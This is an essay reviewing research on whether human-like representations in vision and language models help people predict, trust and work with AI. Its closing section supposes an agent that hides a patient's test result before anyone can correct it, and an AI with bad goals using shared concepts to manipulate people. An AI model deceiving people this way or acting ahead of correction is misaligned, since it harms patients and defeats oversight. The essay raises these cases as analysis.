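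The two Gemini models offer a rough check on whether broader training would have closed the gap without AligNet. They learned from text as well as pictures, and the researchers gave them nearly the same instructions as the human participants. On coarse-grained triplets, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than any of the vision networks had before AligNet training, but worse than all of them afterwards. On fine-grained triplets it beat five of the seven AligNet networks, so the paper's statement that the Gemini models "substantially underperform" is too strong there. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored six points higher than 2.0 Flash on coarse-grained triplets, and the paper mentions no training on Levels or THINGS for either model. Both models are more than a year old, so a supporter of scaling could reasonably expect current ones to have caught up.

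### Accuracy and robustness

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether AligNet made the networks better at ordinary tasks, starting with one-shot classification. They froze each network, trained a simple classifier on its embeddings with one labeled picture per category, and tested it on new pictures. Across four networks and ten data sets, AligNet training improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. DINOv2's score on a data set of cat and dog breeds rose to 2.7 times its original level.

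They then tested robustness. In the BREEDS benchmarks, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles. On all four versions, AligNet training improved every network they tested. It also improved results by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that people can recognize but networks tend to get wrong. Results were mixed for blurry or noisy pictures and for drawings and sculptures, on which the SigLIP networks got slightly worse.

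Some of this improvement came from learning from a strong teacher, which can help even if the teacher has never seen a human judgment. To separate this effect from that of the human data, the researchers repeated the procedure without fitting the teacher to THINGS. The human data mattered a great deal for agreement with people. On coarse-grained triplets, ViT-B reached 56.2 percent with the unadjusted teacher and 67.7 percent with the adjusted one, while DINOv2 fell to 49.4 percent with the unadjusted teacher.

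Most of the gain in one-shot accuracy over the original networks came from the unadjusted teacher, so it would probably have appeared without the human judgments. Adding those judgments improved accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations of network and data set, usually by a small amount. This is evidence that similarity judgments carry information a classifier can use, and the comparison is cleaner than any in the CONCERT experiments.

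The evidence is mixed on whether the benefits of AligNet persist with scale. Among the three ViT networks, the largest was initially furthest from people on coarse-grained triplets and gained the most. When the networks learned from ten examples per category, AligNet added an average of 2.4 points for the smallest, 6.3 for the middle one and 8.3 for the largest. If human knowledge only compensated for a lack of capacity, the smallest should have gained the most, though even the largest has just 305 million parameters. However, SigLIP2, a newer and stronger version of SigLIP, gained less than its predecessor, and on the robustness variants of ImageNet the effect was "negligible or even detrimental." Better general training had apparently already provided some of the same benefit. The researchers suggest that a stronger teacher might restore the advantage, but they left that experiment for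 later.

### Adding context

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not account for context or higher-order relations (relations between relations, as in an analogy). They also note that representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that human judgments contain flaws that a technical system might be better without.

How similar two things seem depends on what a person has in mind. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that fixed distances in a mental space could not account for human judgments, which change with context. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances work well if the dimensions can be weighted differently in each context. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026), Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues tried to build context into the model. Mozer, the last author, had earlier tried to remove contextual effects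 from people's ratings. The researchers point out that developers increasingly use models in place of human raters, so a model that ignores context will give different ratings from the people it replaces.

Their model takes a fourth picture as context and calculates similarity as

s(x, y | c) = xᵀA_c y,

where x and y are the embeddings of two pictures, adjusted by a learned affine map and rescaled to length 1. The matrix A_c is the output of a small network that receives the context picture. If A_c is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the ordinary dot product. Other values give some directions in the space more weight than others.

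A two-dimensional example is enough to show the effect. The first number stands for "animal" and the second for "vehicle," so a dog is (1, 0), a canoe is (0, 1) and a horse-drawn cart is (0.6, 0.8). With equal weights, the dog and the cart have a similarity of 0.6, the canoe and the cart 0.8, and the dog and the canoe 0. The canoe and the cart are the most similar pair, so the dog is the odd one out.

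Suppose the context is a picture of a deer, and A_c gives "animal" a weight of 2 and "vehicle" a weight of 0.5. The similarity of the dog and the cart rises to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and that of the canoe and the cart falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The canoe becomes the odd one out, and its softmax probability rises from 0.36 to 0.57. These numbers are invented, but Born and colleagues show a real triplet like this, in which both the person and the context-sensitive model chose the canoe as the odd one out.

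They trained the model on judgments that Roads and Bradley Love had collected for another purpose. Participants had seen a central picture surrounded by eight others and chosen the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each display into six triplets, each containing the two chosen pictures and one of the six unchosen ones as the odd one out. The central picture served as the context.

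The headline result is a relative improvement in accuracy of up to 15 percent over a version of the same model that has the learned affine map but no access to the context picture. For the AligNet version of SigLIP, accuracy rose from 59.5 to 68.5 percent, a gain of nine percentage points, or 15 percent of the lower score. The appendix lists relative gains of 11.2 to 17.4 percent across six networks, three in their original form and three after AligNet training. The gains for the three AligNet versions range from 14.8 to 15.0 percent.

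Without any further training, the AligNet version of SigLIP scored ten points higher on this task than the original. With the context-sensitive model on top, the difference shrank to 0.3 points, 68.5 percent against 68.2. For the ImageNet classifier, AligNet still added 13 points even with that model on top. Apparently, a network could learn most of what it needed from the new judgments only if its pretraining had been broad.

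The way Born and colleagues constructed the triplets weakens the result somewhat. Nobody in the original experiment chose an odd one out. The researchers acknowledge that their conversion assumes two pictures similar to the central one are also more similar to each other than to the rest. It also means that the correct answer is always a picture the participant had judged less similar to the context. A simple rule of rejecting the picture least like the context might therefore do well without reweighting any dimensions. The researchers compare their model only with versions that ignore the context, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain depends on the psychological theory.

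The formula also gives two pictures the same similarity in either order, whereas Tversky found that people can judge A to be more like B than B is like A. Unlike the AligNet paper, this paper reports no tests of object recognition or robustness, so the only gains shown so far are in predicting people's choices.

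## Whether human-likeness helps people predict, trust and work with AI

AligNet and the context-sensitive model made networks better at predicting people's choices. The compatibility argument also requires people to become better at predicting the networks.

### The argument from shared concepts

People predict one another partly by assuming that they share concepts. A father who asks a babysitter to put the toys away doesn't list them, because he expects the sitter to agree on what counts as a toy. If a machine grouped things as people do, its users could predict its behavior in the same way, including many of its mistakes. If a program sometimes mistakes a husky for a wolf, its users can anticipate the mistake and check its answers about wolves. The original ViT-B network placed lizards near plants, and few users would think to check for that.

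If people could foresee a system's mistakes, they could rely on it where it does well and check it where it does badly, which is roughly what warranted trust means. Communication should also become easier, because a short instruction would refer to the same things for both the person and the machine.

Mozer has stated parts of this argument. He and Soukup gave CONCERT a pitch code based on human perception, partly because people would judge its tunes, and his 2018 definition of human-centric AI includes coordination with people. Muttenthaler and colleagues, including Mozer, presented AligNet as a step toward more interpretable systems. The middle steps, that similar concepts make an AI's mistakes easier to foresee and that this helps people judge when to trust it, are an inference from those texts. Mozer's 2018 denoising paper argued that shared categories make communication more reliable,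 but it applied this to communication between parts of a neural network.

*Cognitive Anthropomorphism* (2020), by the psychologist Shane Mueller, offers independent support for the claim about how people predict machines. Mueller argued that image classifiers often surprise their users because people expect artificial intelligence to work like their own. He proposed three remedies: explaining the system's decisions, teaching users how it differs from them, and building algorithms that match human cognition. Only the last requires a human-like machine, so anyone making the compatibility argument has to show that matching human cognition works better than the other two remedies, or at least adds something to them.

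### Systems Mozer built for people

Mozer's adaptive house of the 1990s had to predict what the person living in it would do. Home automation had made little progress, partly because somebody had to tailor the software to each household, so Mozer wanted the house to program itself by observing its occupants. He told CU Connections that when someone got up from the living room couch, the system would predict from context and past behavior that the person was headed for the bedroom, and would light the way.

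Two design lessons carry over to other systems that work with people. One is to learn from what users already do. The occupant corrected the house with ordinary switches and thermostats, and the house trained on each correction. The other is to count the user's discomfort as a cost. The heating controller predicted when someone would be home, expressed discomfort in dollars, and looked for the settings with the lowest combined cost of discomfort and energy. Its costs were reliably lower than those of three conventional policies, under different weightings of comfort against energy and for both regular and irregular schedules. The house didn't need to represent rooms or evenings as a person does for any of this, and the occupant could undo a wrong guess about the lights with one press of a switch.

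Mozer later worked on tasks in which a person and a program examine the same picture. Programs that help experts search satellite or medical images traditionally draw boxes around regions likely to contain a target, and experts typically reject the boxes. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2017), Ronald Kneusel and Mozer instead made each region stand out in proportion to the program's confidence, so a doubtful region got a little emphasis rather than a box or nothing. This soft highlighting improved joint performance more than boxes did, on both artificial and natural images. The improvement came from the display, which drew on psychologists' understanding of how people direct their attention. The program's own way of recognizing targets could have been quite unlike a person's.

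The largest practical benefit came in medicine. In *Deep Neural Network Improves Fracture Detection by Clinicians* (2018), Robert Lindsey and colleagues, including Mozer, trained a network on 135,409 X-rays annotated by 18 senior orthopedic surgeons. They then asked emergency clinicians to look for fractures in wrist X-rays with and without the network's help. Unaided, the average clinician found 80.8 percent of the fractures and correctly cleared 87.5 percent of the wrists that had none. With the network's help, those figures rose to 91.5 and 93.9 percent.

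This network was human-like in one sense, because it learned from people. But it learned to reproduce the surgeons' answers, which helped the emergency clinicians because those answers were better than the clinicians' own. A network whose readings matched a typical emergency doctor's would have helped less. The experiment compared clinicians' performance with and without the network's help, so it can't show whether an equally accurate network with less human-like representations would have worked as well.

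A human-like representation did much more of the work in a study by Brett Roads and Mozer, *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Classification via Cognitive Theories of Similarity* (2017). They wanted untrained people to make expert distinctions, such as whether a skin lesion is dangerous. Instead of naming the category, a novice picks the reference picture that looks most like the new one, and the category of that reference becomes the answer. The difficulty lies in choosing the references, which requires a prediction of what people will find similar. In a simple model of such choices, the probability that someone matches a new picture q to reference r is

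P(r | q) = s(q, r) / Σ s(q, r′),

where s is similarity as people perceive it and the sum covers all the references on display. Suppose a dangerous lesion has a similarity of 6 to the one dangerous reference and similarities of 3 and 1 to two harmless ones. The novice will answer correctly 60 percent of the time. If the program replaces the more confusing harmless picture with another whose similarity is 1, the figure rises to 75 percent. In real use the program wouldn't know the right answer, so it would need references that work well across many possible lesions.

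Roads and Mozer's full model also allowed for people's attention shifting among visual features. Although skin lesions motivated the work, the experiments used rectangles and faces, in nine classification tasks. Participants who knew nothing about the categories reached high accuracy, even when the task changed from one trial to the next. This is good evidence that a model of human similarity can help people do a job. But the program used the model to predict the novices, much as the adaptive house predicted people. Neither project required people to predict the machine, so neither tests the claim that people can foresee what a human-like machine will do.

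### Names for mathematical skills

In the more recent *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal, Mozer and seven colleagues (2024) asked a language model to describe its own abilities in words. They wanted to know whether language models have something like human metacognitive knowledge, which is what people know about their own thinking, for instance that a problem calls for a skill they have.

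The researchers had GPT-4 name the skill needed for each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. It produced about 5,000 names, most of them too specific to fit more than one problem, such as "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation." They then had GPT-4 merge similar skills, which left 117, and relabel the problems. The problem with that label now came under "understanding of triangles." To solve a new problem, the model picked a skill from the list and then received worked examples with the same label.

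GPT-4 solved 53.9 percent of the test problems this way, compared with 42.2 percent when it received a standard set of worked examples. The skill names account for only about 3.6 points of that gain, because GPT-4 already scored 50.3 percent when the researchers matched examples by broader topics, such as algebra or geometry. It did equally well with examples chosen for their complexity. GPT-4's skill labels also helped Mixtral, a weaker model.

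Didolkar and colleagues say that the labels "look interpretable to humans." People can read them, but they are not always what a teacher would write. The list for a set of grade-school problems includes both "multiplication and addition" and "addition and multiplication," and both "percentage calculation" and "percentage calculations."

A readable label also may not describe how the model solves a problem. GPT-4 chose the labels by reading the problems, and the better scores show that problems with the same label make useful examples for one another. That could be true even if the model's internal procedure was nothing like the named skill. Accuracy on MATH doesn't measure whether people can predict a model's mistakes. A better test of the compatibility argument would be to show people which skills a model has failed at and ask them to predict its mistakes on new problems.

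### Evidence on prediction and communication

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied such predictions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people generalize from what a model gets right or wrong to where else it might succeed. People did this in consistent ways. For example, someone who sees a model solve a hard physics problem will probably trust it with arithmetic. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a model's successes encouraged people to rely on it for questions it got wrong.

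That result supports the middle step of the compatibility argument by showing that accuracy alone does not make reliance safe. It does not show whether human-like representations would fix the problem. A developer might instead train a model to report its uncertainty, or show users a sample of its failures.

An experiment on teaching comes closer to isolating the effect of representations. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), Ilia Sucholutsky, Katherine Collins and colleagues varied a teacher's accuracy separately from its representational alignment with the student, which Mozer's cooperation studies do not do. Machines taught both people and other machines. Students learned more from teachers whose representations were closer to their own, and the researchers concluded that an accurate teacher is not enough. But the experiment covers only one kind of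 communication, teaching by example, and a student can learn from a teacher without being able to predict its errors.

The best-known evidence for human-like representations concerns the machine's own learning. In *Alignment With Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2023), Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relationship between how closely a model's representations align with people's and how well it learns from a few examples. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues write in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (2023) that highly aligned and highly misaligned models can both generalize from much less data than models in between.

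It may seem odd that a badly misaligned model should do well, but information theory offers a simple parallel. Imagine an adviser who answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p. Each answer is worth

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, if yes and no are equally likely to be correct. An adviser who is right 90 percent of the time supplies about 0.53 bits per answer. So does one who is right 10 percent of the time, since a listener who knows this can reverse the answers. An adviser who is right half the time supplies nothing.

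Highly aligned models were also more robust to unfamiliar kinds of pictures, so alignment seems to bring practical benefits. Models at the low-alignment end of the U-shaped curve can also learn efficiently, but the two kinds of model probably aren't equally useful to people. A learning procedure can adjust to a representation that differs systematically from the human one, whereas a busy doctor can't be expected to translate every answer. Sucholutsky's lab says on its page *Alignment between human and AI minds* that this research aims to make AI more compatible with people, but the curve measures what the models can learn, not how well people work with them.

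It can also help if a machine differs from its users. Suppose a doctor and a program each misread one X-ray in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only 1 X-ray in 100. They will disagree about another 18, and each disagreement is a reason to look again. If the program makes the same mistakes as the doctor, both will be wrong about 10 in 100, and no disagreement will alert them. *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (2022), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, shows more generally that a person and a machine can do better together than either two people or two machines. This can happen even if one partner is less accurate, as long as the gap in accuracy stays within a limit that depends on how closely their confidence is correlated.

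A good AI partner's mistakes should therefore be easy to predict but different from the user's. Training a network on human similarity judgments might make its mistakes easier to predict but also more like the user's, so a fair test would have to measure both effects.

### Which human traits to copy

Mozer's own research gives reasons not to copy people in every respect. When people rate things on a scale, recent experience influences their ratings, so a mediocre film may get a higher score after a terrible one than after a masterpiece. In *Decontaminating Human Judgments by Removing Sequential Dependencies* (2010), Mozer and colleagues treated each rating as a mixture of the person's actual impression and the lingering effect of earlier items. They asked people to judge lengths that the researchers already knew, and trained a model to recover the impression from the sequence of ratings.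 The correction reduced the error in people's judgments by more than 20 percent. A follow-up in 2011 extended the idea to judgments of film advertisements and the morality of actions, which can't be checked against a measurement.

Whether to keep a human trait in an AI system depends on what the system is for. A network trained on the raw ratings would learn the distortion along with the opinion, so Mozer's correction required a model of the distortion that a computer could use to subtract it. The study with Roads, by contrast, needed human quirks because the program had to predict what a novice would choose.

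Griffiths has a more general argument for selectivity. In *Understanding Human Intelligence Through Human Limitations* (2020), he traced many features of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication. People have short lives, so they must learn from little data. They have only the computing power of one brain, so they break problems into parts. They can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, so they rely on language and teaching. Machines can train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, use more processors and copy their weights exactly. Griffiths's account implies that they have much less need for the habits that help people work within these limits. It also helps explain why the most capable models have become less like people in some of the ways Serre measured.

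The people an AI is meant to resemble also differ from one another, as Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge in the AligNet paper. Their survey describes research on how musical expectations vary between cultures, which is relevant to a system like CONCERT that has one built-in map of pitch. It also mentions that children's concepts may change so much as they grow that they don't correspond neatly to adults'. A network aligned with the average adult might therefore predict poorly what a six-year-old will misunderstand.

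Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building machines that learn and think with people*, offer a way around some of these problems. They want AI systems to become "thought partners" that work with people on tasks such as planning, learning or writing. A good partner should understand the user, behave in ways the user can understand, and have enough knowledge of the world in common with the user. The researchers, who include Griffiths and Tenenbaum, propose building in an explicit model of the user's beliefs, goals, and limited time and memory. Such a system would work out what an expert, a layperson or a child knows and adapt its approach.

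Under this approach, a machine has to account for human limits but doesn't have to share them. A tutoring program with perfect recall can still predict that a student will forget, as Mozer's did.

Collins and colleagues doubt that scaling alone will produce good partners. They argue that language models trained on human text and feedback imitate human behavior without robustly simulating human thought, and that these models have trouble planning toward new goals. Scaled-up models have become much better at long tasks since 2024, which weakens that part of the case. The drop in performance on questions that people chose for GPT-4 suggests that capability alone is less able to meet their other requirement, that people be able to understand the system. But the article proposes a research program and does not test whether an explicit model of the user works better than a large language model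 that learned about people from text.

### Shared concepts and different aims

Human-like representations may also help a machine learn what people value. Andrea Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this in *Learning Human-Like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024). Their agents chose among actions described in short texts and received rewards based on people's judgments of those actions. The agents differed in representational alignment, meaning how closely their representations of the similarity between actions matched people's. The researchers tested them first on moral judgments and then on ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. More closely aligned agents chose fewer harmful actions while learning and generalized better to new actions.

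A simple formula shows why. An agent can estimate the value of a new action x from actions x_i that people have already rated:

v(x) = Σ s(x, x_i) v_i / Σ s(x, x_i),

where v_i is the rating of action i and s is similarity as the agent represents it. Suppose people give −1 to lying to a patient about a diagnosis and +1 to explaining the diagnosis gently. The agent now considers hiding a test result. If it represents hiding the result as 0.8 similar to lying and 0.2 similar to explaining, it estimates a value of −0.6 and avoids the action. If it pays more attention to the medical setting than to the deception, the similarities might be 0.3 and 0.7. The estimate is then +0.4, and the agent may hide the result before anyone can correct it.

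The formula also shows why representational alignment does not guarantee value alignment. If someone reverses the sign of every rating, every estimate reverses too, and the agent learns to prefer deception as efficiently as it would have learned to avoid it. A human-like representation makes the distinctions people draw easy to learn, but the ratings determine which side the agent prefers. Wynn and colleagues used rewards that reflected people's judgments, so their result is about how quickly and safely a system can learn values from a suitable source.

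Sharing human concepts can make an AI system with bad goals more dangerous, just as a swindler is more effective when he understands how his victim thinks. Cognitive anthropomorphism, Mueller's term for expecting machines to think as people do, adds to the risk. People who expect this may see a system group things and make mistakes as they do, and take it as a sign that the system has similar motives.
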